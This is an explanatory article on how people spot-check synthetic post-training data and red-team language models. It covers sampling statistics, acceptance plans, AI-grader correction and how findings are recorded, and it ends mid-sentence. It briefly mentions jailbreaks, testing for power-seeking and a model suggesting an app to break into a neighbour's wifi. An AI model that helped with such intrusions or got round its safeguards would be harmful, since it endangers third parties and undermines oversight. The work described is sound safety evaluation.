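# Human red-teaming and spot-checks as feedback in synthetic post-training

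## Where people still judge in a synthetic post-training pipeline

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Post-training then shapes how it follows instructions, which requests it refuses and how it works through problems. People once supplied most of the material for post-training. *LAB* (2024) reports about one million human comparisons for Meta's Llama 2, and *ALMA* (2024) reports millions of human annotations for Llama 3 Instruct. In synthetic post-training, other language models write, filter or grade most of the examples.

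People still check the results themselves, mainly through spot-checks and red-teaming. In a spot-check, they read a sample of the synthetic examples and judge whether they are fit to train on. In human red-teaming, they deliberately try to make a trained model behave badly and record what works. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes red-teaming models in order to "discover, measure, and attempt to reduce" harmful outputs. Red-teamers can see what a model learned but have to guess which examples were responsible, while spot-checkers have to guess what a model will learn from the examples they read. When either group confirms and records a failure, developers can respond by adding new training examples or changing the rules that steer generation.

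### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts with example answers, so that it learns to answer similarly. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method, trains the model directly on these pairs. An older method first trains a separate preference model, also called a reward model, to predict which answer people would choose.

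In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a program, such as one that runs test cases on code. It can also be an AI model, either a preference model or a language model that applies a written rubric. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo 2 models with fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order, though not every developer uses all three.

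Models now do much of the work of writing example answers, choosing between pairs and scoring attempts, in large part because they cost less than people. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal spending, where earlier comparisons had usually held the number of examples equal. Synthetic data reached high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. On helpfulness, human data caught up only at budgets roughly a hundred times larger, and on summarization it did not catch up at any budget they tried. One widely used source of human data also did substantially worse than another, even after the usual cleaning. These are average results on two ordinary tasks, however, and a rare harmful example in a training set would hardly change a win rate.

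### A synthetic pipeline in order

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), published by the company Anthropic, is an early case with unusually complete counts. The aim was to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmfulness.

**Principles and seed prompts.** The researchers wrote 16 principles for revising answers and 16 for comparing them, in plain language. They say they chose these in a fairly ad hoc way. They also wrote a few worked examples to show the model the format. The seed prompts came from earlier red-teaming, in which crowdworkers had tried to bait a model into saying something harmful. A pretrained model then imitated these prompts and produced more than three times as many.

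No person wrote, judged or revised the answers at this stage. A model trained to be helpful but not harmless answered each prompt, often badly. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The pipeline then prompted the model to criticise its answer under a randomly drawn principle and rewrite it, collecting four such revisions for each prompt. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the revisions and on answers to ordinary helpfulness prompts.

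The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model estimated which was better under one of the principles. Those estimates became the harmlessness labels, while people still supplied the helpfulness labels. Both sets of labels were used to train one preference model, which then graded answers during reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers tested the models by holding conversations in which two models answered at every turn and choosing the answer they preferred. They made 18,409 of these comparisons across 24 versions of the models.

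| Data in Constitutional AI | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts for fine-tuning | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Helpfulness prompts for fine-tuning | 135,296 | 0 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | 0 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0 | 182,831 |
| Extra red-team prompts for reinforcement learning | 0 | 491,142 |
| Extra helpfulness prompts for reinforcement learning | 0 | 474,300 |

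By these counts, people wrote 23% of the red-team prompts for fine-tuning and about 14% of all the prompts for reinforcement learning, and they supplied 43% of the preference labels. Harmlessness training used no human labels, but it did use tens of thousands of human attacks on an earlier model.

The researchers also informally spot-checked samples from their largest model and found that its critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. The researchers kept the critique step partly because it made the model's reasoning easier to follow.

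Later pipelines usually filter data between generation and training. The pipeline for the Olmo 3 models, also from the Allen Institute for AI, automatically filters out unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition, mentions of other model developers, and code that fails its test cases (*Olmo 3*, 2025). A model, GPT-4.1, wrote the test cases.

### What developers disclose about the human share

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes an alignment process that used about 20,000 human-annotated items in total, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for the reward model and preference training. Models generated over 98% of the data for fine-tuning and preference training.

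More recent reports itemise their datasets in more detail, but it is hard to get a comparable total from them. *Olmo 3* breaks down the 2,268,468 fine-tuning examples for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model by source, not by who wrote them. Prompts from WildChat (real users' conversations with a chatbot) and from OpenAssistant and Aya (two collections with volunteer contributors) make up about 8% of the set. This figure does not measure the human share, because people may also have written some of the mathematics and coding problems, and models wrote the answers even to the prompts that came from people.

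For the same model's preference data, the developers took the preferred answer to each of 200,000 prompts from a large model and the rejected answer from a much smaller model of the same family. They assumed the large model would do better, and nobody compared the answers. People judge the output later, when the team asks candidate versions of the model what it calls "vibe-test" questions and uses the impressions to help decide which version to keep.

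*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on a much larger NVIDIA model, describes its fine-tuning data domain by domain, again without a total for the human contribution. The data includes 3.5 million examples for competitive programming and 3.7 million for mathematics outside formal proofs. People wrote the conversation strategies that a simulated user follows, such as challenging an assumption or asking for clarification. They also defined rubrics for filtering hardware design examples, and outside vendors helped curate difficult search tasks.

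The same report describes one explicit spot-check. The developers machine-translated about 45,000 English safety examples into six languages, translated the results back, and dropped every example whose similarity to the original fell below 0.8. This removed 10 to 15% of the examples in each language. People then read the highest- and lowest-scoring translations to check that the filter was removing clear failures. This is directed review, in which a rule or score determines which examples reviewers see. It was a sensible test of the filter, but the developers learned little from it about the translations that scored just above 0.8, which went into training.

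In some pipelines, a model also decides what to keep. *Autodata* (2026) describes a pipeline where one model writes a legal question with a rubric and another judges whether the pair is good training data. The main criterion is that the model being trained should get varied scores on the question, because it learns nothing from identical scores. The judge may also flag problems in the rubric, but a question can produce varied scores and still rest on a mistaken reading of the law.

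The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) goes through the summary's fields, in which providers state whether they used synthetic data, which models generated it, and which of their services collected user data. A reader could learn from these fields which models generated the data, but not how much of their output a person had looked at.

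### Judging before generation and judging what came out

Most of the human work in these reports happens before generation. People write principles, prompts, worked examples and rubrics to specify what the data should be like, without seeing how a model will interpret them. In *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) describe a practitioner who used a model to generate prompts about social and cultural identity for safety tests, and found that "all the responses were about tacos". One worked example mentioned Mexican food, and it was overriding the other instructions. Nothing in the plan for the dataset would have shown this, so somebody had to read the output to find it.

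Spot-checks and red-teaming are often the last points at which a person reads what the models produced while the training data can still change. After models have written, filtered and graded a dataset, a spot-check can stop a bad batch before training. Red-teaming comes after a round of training and can change the data for the next one. If neither finds a problem, the examples stay unchanged.

The samples people check are small. *R2-Write* (2026), a paper on training models for open-ended writing, validated its AI grading on 100 cases drawn at random from the training set. Human and AI judgements of the report-writing cases agreed 91.3% of the time on average. *PADMÉ* (2026) had three annotators judge each of 150 synthetic preference pairs, which were meant for testing AI graders rather than for training. The human majority agreed with the synthetic label on 73.3% of the pairs, and on 84.6%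 of those that survived filtering. How well such figures hold for the rest of a dataset has to be estimated statistically.

Besides these two checks, pipelines still use direct human judgements in the form of preference labels, especially in training for general conversation. NVIDIA trained the reward model for its smaller Nemotron 3 Nano on HelpSteer3, a set of human preference judgements, and on votes by visitors to the Arena website, who compare answers from competing chatbots. The reward model's training data in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also includes a synthetic set for safety. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same data for another model. Through the reward model, the human labels influence the score of every answer in that stage. But the people who gave them judged older answers from other models and never saw the new synthetic examples, so their labels cannot show that a particular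 new batch has gone wrong.

User feedback is another exception, at least where a developer can keep it. One practitioner told Kapania and colleagues that their organisation had to delete real customer feedback after 30 days, but not a synthetic version of it. User feedback may therefore reach training only after a model has rewritten it.

People can also judge outputs against expert-written rubrics. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), clinicians wrote detailed criteria for good answers to medical cases, and a second clinician reviewed each rubric. A clinician and three AI graders then marked the models' answers. When at least two of the AI graders disagreed with the clinician on a criterion, the clinician reviewed it again and made the final decision. The study evaluated models on five tasks and did not train them. A developer could use the same procedure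 to check a grader before training against it, but the clinicians' time would limit how many tasks it could cover.

The description best fits the large fine-tuning sets in programming, mathematics and translation, where models write nearly all the answers, and programs or other models filter them. It fits conversation less well because human preferences still shape the grader there.

### How practitioners check synthetic data

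Technical reports describe finished pipelines and include little about daily routine, so the interviews by Kapania and colleagues are more useful for that. They spoke to 19 practitioners who build generative AI and to 10 specialists in responsible AI, from 14 organisations in the United States, between May and August 2024.

Manual inspection was the most common way the practitioners validated synthetic data, and they called it "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One looked at examples every few weeks and often found that the model had not followed its instructions. Another generated a dataset and scrolled through it to see whether it made sense. The practitioners admitted that inspection was hard to keep consistent when different team members did it.

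Other methods were rarer. A few teams ran small studies with doctors or trust-and-safety staff, and also trained on a small synthetic set to see whether performance improved. One team counted an output as high quality if the generating model's confidence in it was above 90%, and recognised that this was circular. A practitioner who simulated user data had no method for evaluating the data itself and judged it by how useful it proved later.

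Validation was difficult partly because people could not say what they were looking for. They wanted data that was diverse and natural, but often had no real data to compare it with. Some fell back on counting duplicates, though a thousand different examples can still leave out most of the situations that matter. The volume and variety that made synthetic data attractive also made it slow to read, and several participants called validation a bottleneck. Red-teaming was also slow. One practitioner said that a hired security expert could spend up to 45 minutes on a single sample, which made a "cheap and dirty" automated version far more attractive.

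Deadlines also discouraged checking. One practitioner said that "people just don't want to do [the validation] right now" because everything else is urgent, and hoped to deal with quality problems later. Another described several failed attempts to document synthetic data better.

The study is small and covers evaluation data as well as training data, so it cannot show how often a given developer checks its training sets. It also predates the largest pipelines described above. Still, the participants were describing their own habits and had little reason to make them sound more careless than they were.

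## How much a spot-check of synthetic data can show

When someone looks through a synthetic dataset and sees nothing wrong, how much they have learned depends on how many examples they read and how they chose them. Suppose a developer has generated 1,000,000 conversations for fine-tuning, and reviewers read 300 of them picked at random. If they find no defects, meaning examples that would teach the model unwanted behaviour, the full set could still contain about 10,000 defects.

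### What a clean sample rules out

Let p be the defect rate, the share of conversations that are defects. A conversation picked at random is fine with probability 1 − p, so a random sample of n conversations contains no defects with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a sample of 300, that probability is about 5% if the defect rate is 1%, 74% if it is 0.1%, and 97% if it is 0.01%. Reviewers who read 300 conversations would usually find no defects even if the set held 1,000 of them.

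If a random sample of n examples is clean, the 95% upper bound on the defect rate p is about 3/n. This comes from setting the probability of a clean sample, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of random samples of that size would be clean. That is a weaker statement than a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what the developer already knew about the pipeline.

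| Clean reads | Upper bound on the defect rate | Defects this allows in 1,000,000 | Reading time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 1,500 hours |

Lowering the bound on the defect rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as much reading. A few hours of reading is enough to rule out a badly broken pipeline, but ruling out a rare defect takes one person months.

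The bound rises if the reviewers find defects. It is about 4.7/n with one defect in the sample, 6.3/n with two, and 7.8/n with three, so one defect in 300 reads is compatible with a defect rate of up to 1.6%. Deleting the defective conversation barely helps, because it is evidence about the 999,700 conversations that nobody read.

The formula also requires every conversation to have the same chance of selection. Suppose the million conversations came from 1,000 prompt templates, with 1,000 conversations each, and ten of the templates are broken and produced only defects. The defect rate is 1%, and a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one defect. But if the file is sorted by template and a reviewer reads the first 300 conversations, they all come from one template, and the chance of seeing a defect is 1%. Scrolling through a file, as some practitioners interviewed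 by Kapania and colleagues did, can easily produce this kind of sample.

Finally, the arithmetic assumes that reviewers recognise every defect they read, which is optimistic.

### Dataset size

The 3/n bound does not depend on the size of the dataset. A clean random sample of 300 gives a bound of about 1% whether the set has 10,000 conversations or 100 million. Size matters only when the sample is a large part of the set. In a set of 1,000 conversations, 300 clean reads lower the bound to 0.8%, or 8 defects, because reviewers have already checked 30% of the set.

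Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, calculated how many items reviewers would have to check in two existing datasets to meet the same strict standard. Reviewers would need to check 585 items in a set of 3,380 sentences and 682 in a set of 24,799. The second dataset is more than seven times as large but would require only 17% more checks.

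A fixed percentage is a poor rule for choosing a sample size. Checking 5% of 1,000 conversations means reading 50, and if they are all clean, the defect rate could still be almost 6%. Checking 5% of a million means reading 50,000, and a clean result would lower that limit to about 0.006%, but this may be far more work than the decision requires.

The possible number of defects grows with the dataset. A 1% bound on the defect rate allows up to 100 defects in 10,000 conversations and up to a million in 100 million. For some harms the number of bad examples matters more than their share, so a developer who makes a dataset ten times larger and repeats the same spot-check may be accepting ten times the risk with no change in the audit result.

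### Sample sizes in practice

Research datasets in natural language processing give some idea of how much data people usually read when checking its quality. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024) reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets. Only 18% of those with human annotation reported an error rate. Of the 80 error rates in the survey, 64 came from reading a subset of the data. The median subset was 200 items. The mean was about 1,306 because a few teams read far more than the rest. None of the publications justified its sample size statistically, and many picked a round number such as 100 or 200.

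These datasets came from leading conferences and were more popular than average, so practice elsewhere is probably worse, according to the survey. Its counts include only what the publications reported, and some teams may have checked more than they wrote down.

The survey's closest comparison to synthetic data is the group of 293 publications whose datasets people had neither written nor labelled. These datasets consisted of existing material or had automatically generated labels. Only 16 of the publications reported any human validation. Ten gave error rates, which ranged from 1.4% to 16.6%, with a median of 8.55%. Most of this work predates today's synthetic pipelines, so the rates may not carry over, but it shows that teams often skipped validation when no person had made the data.

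A modest sample can give a rough estimate of error rates at this level. Klie and colleagues calculated that if 5% of the items in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, a sample of 100 gives a margin of about 4 percentage points either way, and a sample of 200 gives 2.75 points. They recommend reading at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. This is sensible for ordinary labelling errors but much less useful for rare harmful examples, because finding no defects in 500 items is still consistent with a defect rate of 0.6%, or 6,000 defects in the set of a million conversations.

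The figures in newer papers on synthetic data have similar margins of error because the samples are small. Agreement on PADMÉ's 150 preference pairs, for example, was 73.3%. If those pairs were a random sample, agreement across the full set could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 80%.

A spot-check can also mislead because of how the sample is drawn or how the labels are judged. TACRED is a dataset of sentences labelled with the relations between people and organisations. Its creators inspected 300 examples and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. Other researchers later inspected the whole dataset and put the rate at 23.9%. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych use this case to argue for larger samples, but chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. If 23.9% of the labels had been wrong by the original inspectors' standard, a random sample of 300 would have contained about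 72 errors, give or take 15, and they found about 20. Either the sample was not random or the two groups judged the same kind of label differently. In both cases, inspecting 3,000 examples in the same way would have narrowed the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Often a developer only needs to know whether a batch is good enough to train on, not its defect rate. Acceptance sampling, which the US military originally used to check equipment on delivery, is a way to decide this. Reviewers read n randomly chosen examples, accept the batch if they find at most c defects, and reject it otherwise.

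To choose n and c, the developer first chooses an acceptable defect rate and a higher, unacceptable one. The developer then sets the risk of rejecting a batch at the acceptable rate and the risk of accepting one at the unacceptable rate. Either decision is tolerable for a batch whose defect rate falls between the two.

Suppose a defect rate of 0.1% is acceptable and 1% is not. The simplest plan is to read 300 conversations and accept the batch only if none is defective (n = 300, c = 0). A batch with 1% defects passes about 5% of the time, but a batch with 0.1% defects passes only 74% of the time, so the plan rejects about a quarter of good batches. Reviewers can fix this by allowing one or two defects and reading more conversations.

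| Conversations read (n) | Defects allowed (c) | Chance of passing at 0.1% defects | Chance of passing at 1% defects | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 74% | 5% | 15 hours |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 5% | 24 hours |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 5% | 31 hours |

The cheapest plan may still be the right one for synthetic data, because the developer can afford to reject some good batches if generating a replacement batch costs less than 16 hours of a reviewer's time.

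Reviewers can also stop early by using sequential sampling, in which they decide after each example whether to accept the batch, reject it or keep reading. With a 5% risk of a wrong decision at each of the two rates above, the standard formula accepts a batch after about 326 reads without a defect. Each defect adds about 254 reads to the number needed for acceptance, and reviewers reject the batch if they find two defects in the first 185 or so reads. A good batch takes about 400 reads on average, compared with 628 under the fixed plan with similar risks.

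Klie and colleagues proposed using acceptance sampling for annotated data and found it could cut the number of items to check by up to 50% compared with estimating the error rate, with the same statistical guarantees. They tested it by simulation on two datasets with known errors, treating an error rate of 1% as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable. In a set of film reviews with about 2% errors, estimating the rate would have taken 992 or 1,993 reads, depending on the rate assumed beforehand. A fixed plan took 682 reads, and a sequential plan averaged 462. Since 2% lies between the two target rates, the plans sometimes accepted the data and sometimes rejected it. The second dataset had 6.4% errors, and the sequential plan averaged 92 reads because errors turned up quickly.

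Deciding whether to accept a batch takes less checking than estimating its defect rate, but the developer does not learn that rate and cannot easily use the result to compare two pipelines.

The stated risks apply only to a single test. Suppose a batch with 1% defects fails, and the team draws another 300 conversations from it, hoping the first sample was unlucky. Each attempt has about a 5% chance of passing, so after ten attempts the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A rejected batch therefore has to stay rejected until somebody changes it.

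Developers must also decide what counts as a batch. If they test the million conversations as one batch, 300 reads may be enough. If they divide the set into 100 batches of 10,000 and apply the same plan to each, they need 30,000 reads. The extra reads help catch a fault confined to one part of the pipeline. Suppose one batch has 1% defects and the others have none. The whole set then has 100 defects, a rate of 0.01%, and a sample of 300 from it would include only about three conversations from the faulty batch. It makes sense to batch together conversations that could share a fault, such as those with the same prompt template, language or version of the generating model.

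### What published audits read

One recent audit covered far more than a few hundred items. *XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 8,598 multi-turn conversations that tests how models combine knowledge from different sciences. Models wrote the questions and reference answers, and three models checked the difficulty and subject mix of each turn. Six PhD students then inspected half of the dataset, checking that each item was coherent and realistic, had a valid answer and followed the intended pattern. They judged 0.4% of the items problematic. The team screened the other half for the features those items shared.

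Reading half of a dataset is a very strong check if the half is chosen at random, but Gong and colleagues do not specify whether theirs was. If a kind of defect occurs in five conversations, a random half has a 97% chance of including at least one of them. Screening the other half for known problems would then catch most faults that occur more than a handful of times, if the screening criteria describe them well. Reviewers could test the criteria by reading a random sample from the screened half.

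The XDomainBench audit was feasible because the dataset is small and meant for evaluation. Reviewing half of the million conversations at three minutes each would take 25,000 hours. On the training side, the spot-checks for R2-Write and Nemotron 3 Ultra tested a grader and a filter, so neither measures the defect rate of a whole training set.

In some pipelines, such as Autodata's, models do the entire audit. A model can read every item, so its result has no sampling error. But it can make the same mistake on every similar item, and reading more items does not reduce that error.

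The choice of model and prompt can also change the result a lot. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, had language models label business texts and found that seemingly minor choices, such as the wording of the prompt, shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Their draft concerns management research, and a well-tested defect grader may vary less. Still, a developer who reports that a model found defects in 2% of a dataset should know whether it would have found them in 10% with a different prompt.

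Camuffo and colleagues cite work showing that even a labeller that is right 95% of the time can bias a comparison if its errors are related to what is being compared. For example, if a grader is more lenient towards text from one generating model, that model's data will look cleaner even if it isn't.

### Directed review

An AI grader can still be very useful for directed review, where it chooses what people read. Suppose the million conversations contain 1,000 defects (0.1%), and the grader flags 20,000 conversations that contain 900 of them (4.5%). Reviewers who read 500 of the flagged conversations would find about 22 defects. If they read 500 conversations chosen at random from the whole set, they would find 0.5 on average.

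This is a large improvement for finding and fixing defects. Twenty-two examples are often enough to see a pattern and trace it to a prompt or template. The developer could also drop all 20,000 flagged conversations without reading them, losing 19,100 good ones along with the 900 defects. This may be reasonable when replacements are easy to generate. The main danger is that the false alarms may be concentrated in one subject, such as medicine, in which case dropping them would remove most of the good examples of how to discuss it.

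Directed review gives the developer very little information about the 980,000 conversations that the grader did not flag. In this example they contain 100 defects, a rate of about 0.01%, but the developer does not know that. If reviewers read 500 of them at random and find no defects, the rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the 3/n bound, or about 5,900 defects. The reviewers would get much the same result whether the grader had caught nearly all of the defects or only 13%. Showing that the unflagged rate is as low as 0.01% would take reading about 30,000 conversations without finding a defect, as many as the check would have required without a grader.

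The error rate among flagged examples is also easy to mistake for the error rate of the whole dataset, as happened with TACRED. One team put its error rate at around 50%, based on what Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych describe as a smaller and biased sample. Other researchers later inspected the full dataset and found a rate of 23.9%. Klie and colleagues say that automatic error detection helps people find errors, but they still recommend random sampling for measuring how many there are.

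A team that can read 1,000 conversations might choose 700 that the grader flagged and a random 300 from the rest. Only the random sample would reveal a common fault that the grader does not recognise, so it is worth reading even though the team will usually find nothing in it.

### Correcting an AI grader with human checks

It is possible to combine the grader's labels with the reviewers' in a single estimate. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses the AI labels for every item and corrects them with a random sample that people have also checked. If a label is 1 for a defect and 0 otherwise, the estimate is:

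estimated defect rate = mean AI label over all items + mean of (human label − AI label) over the checked items

Suppose the defect is needless flattery of the user, and an AI grader flags it in 30% of the million conversations. Reviewers read a random sample of 1,000. They see no needless flattery in 40 that the grader flagged, and they find it in 10 that the grader passed. The human label minus the AI label is −1 for the 40, +1 for the 10 and 0 for the other 950, which averages −0.03. The corrected estimate is 30% − 3% = 27%.

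The grader labelled every conversation, so its 30% has no sampling error, and all the uncertainty comes from the correction. The variance of the differences is 0.05 − 0.03², or 0.0491. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 25.6% to 28.4%. With the human labels alone, the estimate would still be 27%, but the interval would run from 24.2% to 29.8%. Without the grader, reviewers would need to read about 4,000 conversations to get the narrower interval.

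The correction works even if the grader is biased, because the random sample measures the bias. A poor grader widens the interval but doesn't make it misleading. This is a large advantage over an audit that uses only models.

For rare defects, though, the simple version of the method can give a less precise estimate than the reviewers' labels alone. The grader described earlier flags 2% of the conversations when only 0.1% are defects. In a random sample of 3,000, it flags about 60, and reviewers might find that three are defects and 57 are false alarms. The corrected estimate is 2% − 1.9% = 0.1%, which is right, but its margin of error is about 0.5 percentage points either way, five times the estimate. The reviewers' labels alone, with three defects in 3,000 conversations, give an interval of about 0.02% to 0.29%. The corrected estimate is less precise because subtracting so many false alarms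 adds more noise than the grader's information removes.

A better version replaces the grader's yes or no with the estimated probability that a person would find a defect. If past checks show that 4.5% of flagged conversations are defects, each flagged conversation counts as 0.045 instead of 1. This keeps false alarms from making the estimate worse, but in this example it reduces the variance by only about 4% compared with human labels alone. As long as reviewers read a uniform random sample, they spend nearly all their time on conversations where the answer is obvious.

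### Adaptive auditing

Reviewers can read more of the doubtful conversations and still estimate the overall rate if they select conversations at random with known probabilities. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates those probabilities as human labels come in. One or more AI judges score each item as it arrives. A model trained on the earlier human labels predicts what a person would say and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The method uses this uncertainty to set the probability that the item is randomly selected for human review. At the start, when there are too few human labels to learn from, every item has the same probability.

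The estimate then weights each human judgement by one divided by the conversation's audit probability. In the running example, the developer might audit flagged conversations with probability 0.05 and the others with probability of about 0.002. Reviewers would then read about 1,000 flagged and 2,000 unflagged conversations, the same total of 3,000 as before. Each flagged conversation they read stands for 20, and each unflagged one for 490. They would find about 45 defects in the flagged group, which represent 900 in the full set, and probably none in the unflagged group.

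Without weighting, 45 defects in 3,000 reads would suggest a defect rate of 1.5%, fifteen times the true figure. To correct for this, the developer has to know each conversation's probability of selection. If reviewers choose conversations because they look odd, nobody can tell how many others each one represents. Every item must also have some chance of selection. In the Nemotron 3 Ultra check, translations with middling scores had none, so no weighting can recover information about them.

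Even with good weights, the rare defects that the grader misses are still the hardest to estimate. Based on the 1,000 flagged reads, the flagged group contains between about 640 and 1,160 defects. Reviewers found no defects in the 2,000 reads from the rest, but the rate there could still be as high as 0.15%, which would mean up to 1,470 more defects. Finding a single defect in those reads would add 490 to the estimate. Adaptive auditing uses the reviewers' time better, but the 3/n bound still applies to whatever the grader rates as safe.

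Gao and colleagues show that the best audit probability is proportional to the standard deviation of the human label, given everything known about the item beforehand, so items whose human labels are harder to predict are audited more often. These are not necessarily the items on which the AI judges are unsure or disagree. In the simulations, selecting items by the judges' uncertainty did about as well as random selection, and selecting by their disagreement did markedly worse. The learned rule needed about 10% fewer human labels than random selection.

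In tests, the intervals still covered the true value as often as they should when the judges were biased, when their errors were highly correlated, and when all the judges failed on the same 8% or so of the items. The random audits guarantee this coverage even if the judges are not accurate or independent, which matters when the grader and the generator may share blind spots.

The method also lets a team watch the interval narrow and stop when it is satisfied. With ordinary confidence intervals, repeatedly checking the result and stopping at a convenient moment makes errors more likely, for the same reason that retesting a rejected batch does. Gao and colleagues use intervals that remain valid however often the team checks. On votes from Chatbot Arena, they needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.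 Their simulations used a true rate of 50%. But measuring a rare defect is much harder than estimating how often people prefer an answer, and an interval 10 points wide could not show whether a dataset has 0.1% defects or 1%.

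## How human red-teamers search for failures

Rare failures seldom turn up in a random sample, but red-teamers can search for them. They choose a question, read the answer and adjust their next attempt, so they may find one within hours. However, they usually cannot tell how common the failure is in ordinary use.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the term "red-teaming" to the US military, which used it in the 1960s when modelling how the Soviet Union would act. Computer security specialists later adopted it for exercises in which one group thinks like an attacker. With language models, red-teamers may also play ordinary users, since some failures occur without an attacker.

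### Planning a campaign

A red-teaming campaign is a planned round of tests on one model or one area of risk. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs campaigns with outside experts. Staff first choose the areas to test, based on early results, problems with older models and the ways people are likely to use the new one. Ideally, they also write down who could be harmed in each area, and by whom. The outside testers can then add areas the staff missed. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the campaign for its o1 models covered jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), plans for real-world attacks, the natural sciences and AI research.

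The areas being tested determine which testers the developer needs. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, experience with misinformation and bias mattered more.

The developer also chooses which version of the model to test. A snapshot from before safety training can inform the first rounds of post-training, but it is harder to use, and later training may remove many of its failures. A later snapshot shows which failures remain. The released product is closest to what users encounter, but it also has filters and monitoring. If a filter blocks a harmful answer, the tester may never learn that the model wrote it. A team that wants to improve its training data therefore has good reason to also test the model without the filters.

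Testers need instructions and a way to reach the model. A programming interface lets them run many prompts automatically, while a chat window encourages exploration. A specialised feedback tool can show several answers side by side and collect the results in one format. Open-ended instructions leave more room for unexpected findings, but they do not guarantee variety. Feffer and colleagues found that testers with little time sometimes kept returning to the same area because harmful answers were easy to get there.

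### From a bad answer to a usable finding

A bad answer becomes a finding only after somebody confirms it and records enough for another team to reproduce it. Ahmad and colleagues say a record usually contains the prompts and answers, a category, a risk level and notes on how the tester chose that level. A post-training team also needs the exact model version and some idea of how often the failure recurs.

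Suppose a tester mentions having chest pain on long runs and asks for a marathon training plan, and the model writes one without suggesting a doctor. A good record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The full text, including any standing instructions to the model | Lets others repeat the test |
| Model version | Snapshot of 3 March, filters off, usual settings | Identifies the training round to examine |
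| Why it is wrong | The plan could be dangerous and breaks the principle on urgent medical risks | Separates a failure from an answer the tester disliked |
| Recurrence | 3 of 20 exact repeats, 8 of 20 reworded versions | Helps tell an isolated slip from a pattern |
| Severity | High, because a user could follow the plan | Helps decide what to fix first |

Recurrence matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Three failures in 20 repeats give an estimated failure rate of 15%, though anything from about 3% to 38% is plausible. If the true rate is 15% and a fix changes nothing, a single repeat will still look fine 85% of the time. Twenty repeats would all look fine only about 4% of the time, so they are much better evidence that the fix worked.

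Scoring severity involves judging separately whether the model did what the tester asked and whether the answer could cause harm. A model may agree to a dangerous request and then write nonsense. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of standard can change the measured success rate. They ran eight automatic graders on the same answers from two older open models. For one model, the share of successful attacks ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the grader, while a human annotator put it at 5.0%. Two of the graders disagreed about which model was easier to attack.

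The success rate also depended on the cutoff. Wan and colleagues found a rate of 4.6% across both models when they counted scores of 3 or more on a five-point scale as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only the top score. Their human labels came from one person and aren't definitive, especially since raters often disagree about harm. Still, a developer that reports a success rate without the grader and the cutoff leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it.

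The team then groups duplicates. In its 2022 campaign, Anthropic found that some crowdworkers finished more paid tasks by reusing a template and changing only a word or two. Two hundred such conversations may amount to one finding. The number of testers who reached the same failure independently is still worth recording, because it gives some idea of how easily users could encounter it by accident.

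When red-teamers hand over their findings, staff decide whether an existing rule covers each one. If the model broke an existing rule, the training team can start correcting the behavior. If no rule applies, somebody first has to decide what the model should have done. Ahmad and colleagues give an example from tests of GPT-4o's speech feature, in which the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI wanted the model to use only its preset voices, and used the red-teaming data to build safeguards and tests for any departure from them.

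### Success rates and clean results

A campaign's success rate is the share of attempts that produced a failure. Testers choose their attempts because they expect them to cause trouble, so this rate can be far higher than the failure rate in use. For one kind of conversation, the two are related like this:

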